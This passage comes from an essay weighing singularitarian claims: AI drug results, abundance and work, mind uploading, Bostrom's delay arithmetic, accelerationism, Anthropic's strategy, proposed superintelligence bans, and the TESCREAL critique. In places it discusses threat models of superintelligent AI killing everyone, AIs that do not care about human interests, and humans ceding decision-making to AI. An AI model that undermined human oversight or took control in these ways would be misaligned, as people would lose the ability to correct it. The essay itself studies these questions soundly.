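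Clinical results for AI-designed drugs are encouraging but modest. According to AIAIAI.FYI, none had full FDA approval by October 2026. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. Gardner (2026) reported in *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* that in June it beat an established psoriasis pill in a direct comparison. Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is debatable, because its discoverer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

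Rentosertib is a better example, since Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the target and the molecule. In a trial of 71 people with a fatal lung-scarring disease, published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity in twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. Only 18 patients took that dose, so a larger trial could overturn the result. Other AI candidates have failed in phase 1 or phase 2, as most drugs do. The lack of approvals is weak evidence against Amodei's forecast, though, because no drug designed by the far stronger models of 2026 could have finished its trials yet.

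### Who owns the abundance

Cheap goods help only people who can pay for them. Andreessen answers with William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of its value, while the rest goes to society. That estimate covers past innovation in an economy where most people earned a living by working, so it doesn't show how people would get an income if machines did the work.

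Andreessen also appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. He thinks this guarantees high employment whatever machines can do. Even if it does, it doesn't guarantee good wages. If a machine can do an hour of legal work for a dollar, and people can build as many such machines as they want, nobody will pay a lawyer much more than a dollar for the same hour. Amodei expects comparative advantage to protect workers at first, but thinks AI will eventually become so capable and cheap that the present economic system stops making sense. He suggests a universal basic income as part of the answer, or an economy of AI systems that hand out resources to people, and admits that nobody has yet imagined a good solution. Andreessen rejects a basic income because it would turn people into "zoo animals", so he needs wages to stay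 high permanently.

The income gap between countries is a further difficulty. Amodei notes that output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with $75,000 in the United States. He is less confident that AI can end poverty than that it can cure disease, because corruption and weak institutions are harder to overcome with intelligence than biological problems are.

### What went wrong with earlier utopias

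Altman and Andreessen both look forward to intelligence "too cheap to meter". Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, used those words about electricity in 1954. Nuclear fuel was cheap, but power stations and power lines were not, so people still pay for electricity. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that within a century people would work fifteen hours a week. He was roughly right about how much richer they would become, but they mostly chose to buy more instead of working less. Andreessen's view that human wants are infinite would explain this, but it also undermines his promise, since abundance can't end scarcity if people always want more.

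Other plans failed because of politics. Soviet planners drained the Aral Sea by diverting its rivers to grow cotton in the desert. Andreessen cites this as proof that communism is bad for nature, but the planners believed in technology as firmly as he does. He also says that people solved starvation by inventing the Green Revolution, the high-yield crops of the 1960s. Farmers now grow enough food for everyone, yet more than 600 million people go hungry, mostly because of poverty and war.

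Those crops still saved many lives, and a technology can be worth having even if it falls well short of utopia. Believers can also reply that AI, unlike wheat, might help with the politics. Amodei imagines it making courts more impartial and helping people claim the benefits they are owed. But he sees no strong reason to expect AI to advance democracy or peace in the way he expects it to advance health.

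### Life without needed work

Even if everyone got a share, people might still lack a purpose. Altman observes that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many modern jobs are fake, and he expects future jobs to look fake to us but feel important to the people doing them. Amodei points out that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't much mind. He enjoys swimming and video games even though they produce nothing of economic value.

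In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which nobody needs to work for a living, from deep redundancy, in which nobody needs to make an effort at anything. With fully mature technology, a pill could replace exercise, a device could put a foreign language straight into someone's head, and a machine could raise children better than their parents. Much of what people now do in their free time would lose its point as well.

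Bostrom replies that people could still have pleasure, have experiences of great beauty or depth, and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes that require effort, as golfers do when they aim to get the ball into the hole with clubs rather than by carrying it there. Finally, ties to other people and to traditions would create some purposes that nobody can delegate. For example, a friend who wants a poem written by you wouldn't be satisfied with a better one from a machine.

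Games are a good answer to the fear of boredom, which people in a technological utopia could also remove by adjusting their brains. They are a weaker answer for people who want to be needed, because a game matters only to those who have chosen to care about it. But the purposes that would disappear often depend on other people's misfortunes. Oncologists may find purpose in treating cancer, for example, but nobody would keep the disease to preserve that purpose.

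### Whether the person survives the merger

Kurzweil's plan to merge with machines depends on what makes someone the same person over time. He describes a person as a "mind file", a pattern of information that could run on different hardware. But a machine might copy the pattern without destroying the brain, and the original and the copy would then be two people with the same pattern. If you don't move into the copy while your brain survives, it's hard to see why destroying the brain would move you there.

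Replacing the brain a little at a time avoids having two of you at once, and people already survive the gradual replacement of most of the matter in their bodies. The philosopher Susan Schneider still thinks radical enhancement would be dangerous. "After too many changes, the person who remains may not even be you," she writes in a passage Fortune quotes. No test could reassure the patient, because the person who emerged would sincerely claim to have survived either way.

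Kurzweil also hopes that AI will recreate his father, who died in 1970, from his papers, his DNA and other people's memories. He grants that one could argue the result would not be his father, but thinks it would be more like his father than his father would have been had he lived. This resemblance doesn't address Schneider's worry about whether the person survives. The philosopher Derek Parfit offered a better defence when he argued that identity isn't what matters, so long as someone carries on your memories and plans. On that view a merger might be worth having, but utopians would be promising a successor who resembles you rather than eternal life.

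### Torres's charge

Torres argues that Amodei talks about curing disease to make people think he is on their side. In Torres's view, Amodei belongs to a family of transhumanist movements whose real aim is to replace humanity with posthumans. Torres's main evidence is a passage on "biological freedom" in the 2024 essay, where Amodei expects people to gain full control of their weight, appearance, reproduction and other biological processes. Torres equates this with the "morphological freedom" of the Extropians, who claimed a right to transform themselves into something beyond human.

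The essay supports part of this. Amodei hopes that most people now alive may be able to live as long as they want, and he expects cognitive abilities to improve broadly. He considers uploading a mind into software "almost certainly possible in principle", though probably not within the five to ten years the essay covers. He also says that he avoids a science-fiction tone because it puts people off. But he published all of this under his own name, which suggests he isn't hiding it, and he never says in the essay that posthumans should replace people. He presents enhancement as an individual choice. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he counts radical changes to human biology among the things that could go badly wrong.

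Another passage in the 2024 essay supports Torres's argument more strongly. Amodei worries about people who "opt out" of what AI offers, and he expects the problem to fade with time and with AI's help. The freedom to stay as one is would mean less if almost everyone eventually gave it up. But he compares these people to those who refuse vaccines, which is very different from refusing to become posthuman.

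## Whether AI should be steered, accelerated or stopped

The sixth singularitarian claim is that people have a duty to act now, either to hasten the transformation or to steer it. That duty doesn't follow from a forecast alone. Two people who expect superintelligence within ten years may want opposite things, because one thinks it will end death and the other thinks it will kill everyone. They may also disagree about whether people who don't yet exist matter morally, and whether any law or treaty could change the outcome.

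### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for both accelerating AI and stopping it. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), he asked adherents to work towards greater-than-human intelligence, and to create opportunities to do so if they found none. They also had to want the singularity for everyone, so a person who hoped to be the first to upload their mind and leave everybody else behind didn't qualify.

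Another principle, "Nonsuppression", was that Singularitarians should not hold back technologies they feared. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would lead to a very short worldwide war, yet he opposed regulating it. He argued that a ban would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, and that legislators who had learned to fear nanotechnology would go on to regulate AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to reach the singularity as fast as possible. He argued that somebody would sooner or later build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He also pointed out that 150,000 people were dying every day, and he hoped that his four grandparents, all then alive, would live to see the singularity. He admitted that superintelligent machines might have no use for people and break them up for their atoms. Even then, he thought, dying in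 the creation of something better would be less pointless than dying of old age. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he proposed to get there through open-source AI, and he gave 2010 as the target date.

Yudkowsky changed his mind in stages. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he considered how to give a machine good aims but still treated relinquishment, or giving up the technology, as undesirable. He later judged that he had changed too little. He had added safety as a precaution to a plan that assumed intelligence would make machines good, and he still meant to start programming as soon as his institute had the money. Around 2002 he concluded that he did not yet know how to build such a machine safely. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he described realising that "Nature was still allowed to kill you" even if you did everything you were supposed to do.

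The institute, by then the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), changed direction again in 2023, when it began to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In March of that year Yudkowsky published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* in TIME. He wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large training runs. His main reason was that engineers normally learn from failed attempts, but a failure with superintelligence would leave nobody to try again. In May 2026 MIRI still held that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

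Yudkowsky still forecasts superintelligence, but he now believes there is a duty to stop it rather than to build it, because he came to expect a different outcome. His old objections to bans still apply. A halt could drive the work into secret laboratories, so he now has to rely on a level of international enforcement that he would once have found abhorrent.

In 2000 he also claimed that the details of the singularity should make little difference to what people do. He thought someone who expected only very rapid growth and an end to hunger should divide their efforts much as someone who expected godlike minds would. This seems wrong, because if no superintelligence is coming, there is little point in working out how to give it good aims, and more point in asking who will receive the new wealth.

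### Bostrom's arithmetic

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated the loss from delay on a utilitarian view, which holds that people should produce as much well-being as possible. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. He assumed that an advanced civilisation could use each star's energy to run 10⁴² calculations per second, and that simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ per second. Each star could then support 10²⁵ minds, for a total of 10³⁸. If each mind lived for a century, 10³⁸ lives would be lost for every century of delay, which Bostrom gives as about 10²⁹ a second.

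Many people doubt that a simulated mind would be alive at all, so he also gives a more cautious estimate that assumes ten billion biological people around each star. The loss is still more than 10¹³ lives a second.

So far this is an argument for hurrying. But humanity might also fail to settle the stars at all, and Bostrom's next step is to compare the two losses. Let T be the number of years that the good future would last, D the length of a delay in years, and Δp the increase in the chance of getting there that the delay buys. The delay loses about D/T of the future's value, so it is worthwhile if

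Δp > D/T

Galaxies last for billions of years. If civilization could last for one billion, then lowering existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's prospects, by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should concentrate on reducing this risk, because nobody can delay technology for long enough to matter by comparison. *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that later writers often use his phrase for the cost of extinction, though it originally meant the cost of delay.

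The argument depends almost entirely on T. If humanity faced a 1% risk of extinction every century, it would last 10,000 years on average, and one percentage point of extra safety now would be worth a delay of about a century. David Thorstad has made a similar objection in other work. The argument can justify a delay of ten million years only if the danger passes, and singularitarians usually expect superintelligence to end it by guarding against every later threat. Without a singularity, the argument is therefore much weaker, though the century of delay it would still justify is much longer than most of the pauses people now propose.

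### Tiny chances and possible people

Commenters on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* argued about whether such reasoning is a form of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. The worry applies to Bostrom's numbers because a 10⁻²⁸ chance of securing 10³⁸ lives is worth ten billion lives on average, more than the certain rescue of everyone now alive. A person who names a large enough number can persuade anyone who accepts this reasoning to do almost anything.

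Nick Tarleton, a commenter, replied that Pascal's wager fails because there is no better reason to believe in a god who rewards faith than in one who punishes it, whereas the risk from AI has no equally plausible opposite. Another commenter proposed capping how much any outcome can be worth. A cap blocks the wager, but it makes some people's lives count for less merely because many others exist, which utilitarians have good reason to resist.

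However, the benefit to people now alive can justify reducing AI risk, without relying on tiny probabilities or distant galaxies. If AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone and a policy would cut that to 4%, the policy would save 83 million people now alive, on average. The objection is stronger against a donor who gives to AI safety instead of a hospital because the gift might reduce the risk by one part in a trillion.

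Bostrom's argument also counts people who will exist only if somebody creates them. Most people don't think a couple wrongs a child by deciding not to have it. On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad because of what it does to people who exist or will exist anyway. Bostrom agreed in 2003 that this view changes the conclusion. If nobody now alive could live to enjoy the cosmic future, each person would lose about forty years of life to extinction, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. If people now alive had even a small chance of living that long, they would have a reason to hurry, since they might otherwise die of old age first.

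Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked out that case. People have about 40 years left on average. With superintelligent medicine, he supposes, they could keep the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching the machine has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it still raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

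which holds for any x below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be one third. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal.

In his models, a delay is often best when waiting makes the machine safer, so he doesn't conclude that developers should launch at 97%. The delay is usually months or a few years, and preferably comes once the machine exists and researchers can test it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

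His models overstate the harm of short delays. To match an average of 40 remaining years of life, he gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. But most people are nowhere near death, and by his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth every year, his simplest formula gives an optimal wait of eight months. With the actual death rate, it gives about eleven years, or a little less because people now alive will get older. The risk would fall to around 6% in that time.

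The comparison with surgery is also weak because a patient can refuse an operation, whereas nobody could opt out of a launch. Bostrom says that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He also stresses that the analysis isn't his final verdict, since it leaves out future generations. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

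The next table shows how much a year's delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to offset the harm it causes, with every death counted equally.

| Whose lives count | Cost of a year's delay | Reduction in risk that makes up for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone who could live in the next billion years | One billionth of the total | 0.0000001 percentage points |
| People now alive, if AI would end all deaths | 62 million lives | 0.75 points |
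| People now alive, if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 6.2 million lives | 0.075 points |

The last row is closest to a world without a singularity, where AI is a useful medical tool. Delay does much less harm in that world, though AI that is only a medical tool is also less likely to kill everyone.

### Effective accelerationism

Four people writing under pseudonyms launched effective accelerationism, or e/acc, online in 2022. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good using evidence and calculation. Many effective altruists fear AI. In 2023 *Forbes* identified the best known of the four, "Beff Jezos", as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

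Verdon's argument begins with thermodynamics. The physicist Jeremy England derived a lower limit on the heat a system gives off when it copies itself. The harder a change is to reverse, the more it must add to the world's entropy (roughly, its disorder). England suggested that matter with a steady supply of energy may tend to organise itself into forms that absorb and spread that energy well, and that life might have begun this way.

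The founders of e/acc go much further. They see life, markets and AI as each better than the last at using up energy, and think people should follow the "will of the universe" by building a civilisation that uses as much energy as possible. They measure success on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they can use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy.

England's limit doesn't support this, because it gives the least entropy that a process can produce and doesn't imply that matter tends to produce the most. Even if nature did tend towards ever greater energy use, it wouldn't follow that this is good. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that statements about what is don't, on their own, imply what ought to be. Accelerationists themselves hope that AI will stop ageing and cancer, which are also natural tendencies.

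The thermodynamic argument also applies regardless of who uses the energy. Machines that had replaced people might use it faster than people ever would, and by this standard they would be an improvement. Some accelerationists accept this because they value intelligence whether or not it is human. But thermodynamics gives people who want humanity to survive no reason to change their minds.

Accelerationists' political arguments don't depend on their claims about physics. They argue that officials know less about AI than developers do, that large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin small ones, and that a government or company with sole control of AI would be more dangerous than many competing systems that keep one another in check. The last argument is serious, and many people who favour regulation also fear concentrated power. But competition doesn't protect bystanders.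 A company that skips safety tests releases its product sooner, while everyone shares the extra danger. Competing AIs would restrain one another only when that served their own goals, and their rivalry could harm people outside it, as wars between armies often harm civilians.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Marc Andreessen argues that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". He may be right that delay would lead to deaths, but he ignores the deaths it could prevent. Even if AI would end every death, a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save about 83 million people in expectation, while 62 million would die because of the delay. Slowing the largest general-purpose models also need not slow AI for drug discovery. The charge of murder is also too broad, since it would apply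 to anyone who spends money on a holiday instead of medical research.

Much of what accelerationists want, such as cheaper energy and better medicine, would be worth having even without a singularity. But they would lose their grounds for claiming that almost any restraint on AI would do more harm than good. AI would be more like aviation, where safety rules make flying more expensive but have saved many lives.

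### Building while warning

A third group thinks that superintelligence may be catastrophic but works towards building it anyway. Shane Legg made the basic argument in 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind, in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He expected that making AGI safe would take longer than building the first one, so anyone who finished the safety work before building would be too late to matter. He preferred to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI". Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, answered that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless you know that your plan leads to a good outcome. Yudkowsky was also unimpressed by people who ignored unsolved problems because someone else might build AGI first.

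Dario Amodei makes a similar case in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He fears AI that turns against people, helps a lone killer make a biological weapon, or helps a dictator seize permanent power. He counts AI companies, including his own, among the organisations that might abuse AI. But he thinks stopping is unrealistic because the method for building powerful AI is so simple that if one company stopped, others would build it nearly as fast, and if every democracy stopped, autocracies would continue. He wants to deny China advanced chips to give democracies a few years' lead, and to use part of that lead to build AI more carefully. He would start with laws requiring developers to disclose what they find, and tighten regulation if the evidence of danger grows.

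This position requires that Anthropic's rivals would carry on without it, that Anthropic is more careful than they are, and that its presence doesn't make everyone go faster. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a company needs leading models to influence the industry, and each leading model gives competitors a reason to hurry.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The organisers also cite the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea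 Pearl, Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than a thousand signatures, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (November 2026).

Accelerationists and people who want a halt are unlikely to agree fully on what Anthropic should do instead. But the point about pausing is strong. Anthropic can reply that if it paused alone, it would give the lead to less careful companies. That is also its reason for building AI in the first place, and a company that reasons this way would not stop by itself at any level of danger, as long as someone else was willing to continue. It can still work for an agreement under which everyone stops, and outsiders can judge how hard it tries.

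The argument for racing to build powerful AI is much weaker if no singularity comes. It assumes that whoever builds the first very powerful system will shape what follows, but in an ordinary industry the second or tenth company can still raise standards. Without a singularity, a company that warned of superintelligence would have been wrong about its main fear, though its precautions against biological weapons would still be useful.

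### Handing over decisions

In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky wrote of the "sovereignty of intelligence". He expected that he was wrong about most deep questions, as earlier generations had been, and trusted greater minds to do better. This suggests that people should eventually defer to superintelligent machines. He later saw a gap in this reasoning, because a machine could understand human interests perfectly and not care about them.

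The question became a public dispute on 25 November 2026, when Axios published *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*. It reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering free will. He distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

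Amodei's distinction is sensible, but handing over many separate tasks can amount to handing over government. A city might let AI set bus routes, then assess benefit claims, then draft its budget, without voting to be governed by a machine. It matters more whether people can still understand a decision, overrule it and take the job back. Expecting a handover is different from recommending one, and people who expect it have more reason to decide now which powers to keep. These concerns apply even without superintelligence, since an ordinary program can wrongly refuse someone a pension.

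### The proposed ban

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Reason*, a libertarian magazine. The title of its November article, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, states its main objection. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban, *Newsweek* reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. The bill has not become law.

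Both versions of the ban are hard to define. A law against superintelligence alone might not apply until somebody had built it, so it would have to specify earlier warning signs, which some existing models may already show. A ban on self-improvement would have to specify how much AI help is allowed, when AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

An American law would also bind only developers within American reach. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) at MIRI propose a treaty that would prohibit dangerous AI research, verify compliance in several ways and allow today's safe uses to continue. They believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, though advances in AI could weaken it. They concede that the political will doesn't yet exist.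 MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) reports that the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson ended a public debate by backing a treaty to ban superintelligence.

Bostrom's 2026 paper lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. A pause that exempted national security might move AI from companies into armies. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could leap ahead when the pause ended, and people would have had no chance to get used to weaker systems. Governments might build an oppressive apparatus to enforce the pause, or never lift it. He thinks a leading developer that uses its lead to run extra tests would face fewer of these risks, because its pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he notes that nobody currently has a lead of more than a few months.

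If superintelligence turns out to be impossible, a law that forbids only superintelligence would do almost no harm. The pause and the rules on precursors would do more, since they would also hold back systems that might have found new drugs or made people's work easier. Lawmakers who doubt that a singularity is coming could therefore support the narrow prohibition as a precaution and still demand good evidence of danger before voting for the other measures.

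## The criticism that singularity belief is a religion or an ideology

Many critics of the singularity ask why people believe in it, rather than testing its claims one at a time. Scholars of religion have answered that the singularity is an old hope of salvation in technical language. Critics of the technology industry have answered that the belief serves AI companies by bringing them money and helping them avoid regulation. The two criticisms need separate evidence, because a person might believe out of religious longing without profiting from the belief, or vice versa.

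### Apocalyptic AI

The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western inventors had been pursuing a religious goal for about a thousand years. Some medieval monks came to see the practical arts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam lost in the Fall. Noble traced this hope through Francis Bacon to space flight, genetic engineering and AI. He found AI researchers who wanted to free the mind from its mortal body.

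Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, made a narrower comparison. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, studied popular books by Ray Kurzweil and by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He found in them three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism, the belief that God would soon end the present world and create a better one:

- Alienation within the world. The authors of 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch wrote after the Romans had destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem, and despaired of the world as it was. Moravec and Kurzweil feel trapped in bodies that learn slowly and die.
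- A heavenly new world. The Book of Revelation promises a New Jerusalem. Moravec expects intelligent machines to sweep across the universe in a "Mind Fire", and Kurzweil writes of the universe "waking up".
- Purified bodies. Paul told the Christians of Corinth that they would rise with bodies that could not decay. Moravec and Kurzweil expect people to move their minds into machines.

Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, describe another resemblance, in the order of events. In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God replaces the Earth. In the technological version, machines first create a paradise for people and then end biological life.

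Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber, founded a church called Way of the Future in 2015. Its stated purposes included worshipping a godhead based on AI. He closed it at the end of 2020, gave its funds of about $175,000 to a civil rights organisation, and announced a revival in 2023. The church never became an important part of the singularitarian movement.

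Geraci's comparison fits Kurzweil and Moravec closely, but not everyone who expects a singularity. I. J. Good's argument doesn't depend on escaping the body or reaching a paradise. Eliezer Yudkowsky now expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and doesn't expect any group of believers to be saved. Such resemblances are also easy to find elsewhere. The people behind the successful campaign to eradicate smallpox thought the world intolerable as it was and worked for one in which bodies no longer suffered from the disease.

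The religious comparison is a stronger criticism if it means that believers ignore evidence, as Luciano Floridi meant when he mocked two "churches" of AI. The conference behind Geraci and Robinson's symposium took place in the Bedford garden of the Panacea Society, a community founded in 1919 whose members believed the town was the site of Eden. They campaigned for England's bishops to open a sealed box of prophecies, and the last of them died in 2012 after a lifetime of waiting for Christ to return. Kurzweil shows something of the same attitude when he grades his own predictions generously. But Yudkowsky abandoned his plan to hasten the singularity when he decided that it was dangerous, and Daniel Kokotajlo has moved his forecasts both earlier and later. A shared story about the end of the world therefore doesn't show that any particular person ignores evidence.

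In the same symposium, Syed Mustafa Ali argued that Geraci had overlooked the history and politics of race and colonialism. Grba (2025) combines the religious and political criticisms in *Insidious Imaginaries*. He notes that people call the singularity "the rapture of the geeks" and doubts that technology companies would ever give up their privileges for everyone's benefit.

### The TESCREAL thesis

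Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, and the philosopher Émile Torres centre their criticism on that political history. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for seven ideologies, which they consider a single bundle with overlapping members and shared origins. They coined it while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for the news site Truthdig, according to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* They set out the full thesis in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024.

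| Ideology | Central belief | One link to AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to exceed present human limits | Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 |
| Extropianism | Humanity should grow without limit, settle space and create posthuman minds | Bostrom and Yudkowsky both wrote on the Extropians' mailing list |
| Singularitarianism | A singularity is coming, and people should bring it about or make it go well | DeepMind's founders met an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a Singularity Summit |
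| Cosmism (the modern kind) | Minds descended from ours should spread through the cosmos | Ben Goertzel, who wrote a cosmist manifesto, popularised the term "AGI" |
| Rationalism | People can and should learn to reason better | Yudkowsky founded its main forum, LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | A funder close to the movement granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017 |
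| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important moral considerations | Elon Musk called a longtermist book a close match for his philosophy |

The historical part of the thesis is that the values behind the pursuit of AGI descend from Anglo-American eugenics, as explained in *The TESCREAL Bundle* from DAIR, Gebru's research institute. Eugenicists wanted to improve human heredity by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others, often by force. The clearest link is Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres argue that the later movements kept the eugenicists' habit of ranking people by intelligence. Their evidence includes a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list in 1996 and apologised for in 2023.

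Gebru and Torres argue that the pursuit of AGI already does harm. Engineers can test a program that reads X-rays because they know what it is for, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a machine meant to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore call AGI an "unscoped" system and think it inherently unsafe. They say companies take writers' and artists' work without consent, pay poor workers very little to label disturbing material, use enormous amounts of energy and release biased systems, and that the promise of utopia, or of rescue from extinction, makes these harms seem acceptable. They would rather see developers build smaller systems for defined purposes.

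Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that the bundle contains people who want opposite things. (The essay appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism.) Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while Marc Andreessen regards slowing it as a form of murder. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in posthumans or in settling the galaxy. Brennan accepts that the acronym can be useful, since Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that our descendants should spread across the stars. A medieval peasant would likewise notice that Republicans and Democrats both want voters to choose their rulers. But people can share the premises of a debate without sharing an ideology, and Brennan thinks Torres rarely makes this distinction. Globaia does make it in its summary of the 2024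 paper, noting that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideas.

Brennan also defends the thought experiments that Torres finds sinister. Philosophers of every school invent repugnant cases to find where their principles fail, and Torres has little evidence that effective altruists act on such cases. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within thirty years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy. That goes a little too far, because values matter when the risk is small. Bostrom's arithmetic favours a very long delay for a little extra safety only because he counts people who don't yet exist.

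The eugenic history matters most to questions of values. If a developer treats intelligence as the measure of a person's worth, it is useful to know where that idea came from and what people once did with it. The history matters much less to whether the forecasts are right. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher developed much of modern statistics while promoting eugenics, and their methods still work. The objection to unscoped systems is also sound without the history, since it would apply equally to an AGI whose builders had no connection to eugenics.

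### Salvation and power

Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned science writer, covers many of the same movements in *More Everything Forever* (2025) and calls their common outlook the "ideology of technological salvation". Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, summarises it as the belief that once people have aligned AI and averted the apocalypse, technology will take care of everything else. Becker objects that people live within physical limits, and that politics is largely about how to share what those limits allow. Anyone who expects unlimited energy and time can avoid such questions. Kirkus Reviews quotes his complaint that a strong longtermist would consider investing in an AI company "a more worthwhile humanitarian endeavor" than saving lives.

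Becker's book ends with a warning against anyone who claims to know "the one inevitable future", in a passage the NZ Herald quotes. Yet in the same passage Becker calls the futures of technological salvation "sterile impossibilities". That is also a confident forecast, and it needs the same kind of argument about physics, computing and economics as the believers' forecasts do.

Farrell, a political scientist, accepts most of Becker's account but suggests that the hope of eternal life may have led people to fund AI models that otherwise looked too speculative. The argument resembles Max Weber's claim that Calvinists' fear of damnation drove them to work and save, and so helped to start modern capitalism, which later ran without the religion. If Farrell is right, the critics are correct about why the research began but can't infer from this that it will fail. Removing the ideology now might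 also change little, because profit is now a sufficient motive.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*, O'Sullivan argues that the heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe to appear as humanity's "reluctant guardians", the only people who understand the danger and who therefore need vast amounts of capital and few restrictions. He also argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under constant algorithmic surveillance. One of his examples is Musk, who warned that superintelligence might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. O'Sullivan reports that Musk's AI company emits 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and other pollutants in Boxtown, a largely Black district of Memphis.

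O'Sullivan's main example is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Employees recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. O'Sullivan concludes that "it was never about saving humanity". The episode shows that money outweighed the mission. But it also shows that belief in the mission did not only serve the powerful, since two of the directors who voted to remove Altman had ties to effective altruism and used their power against the company's commercial interests.

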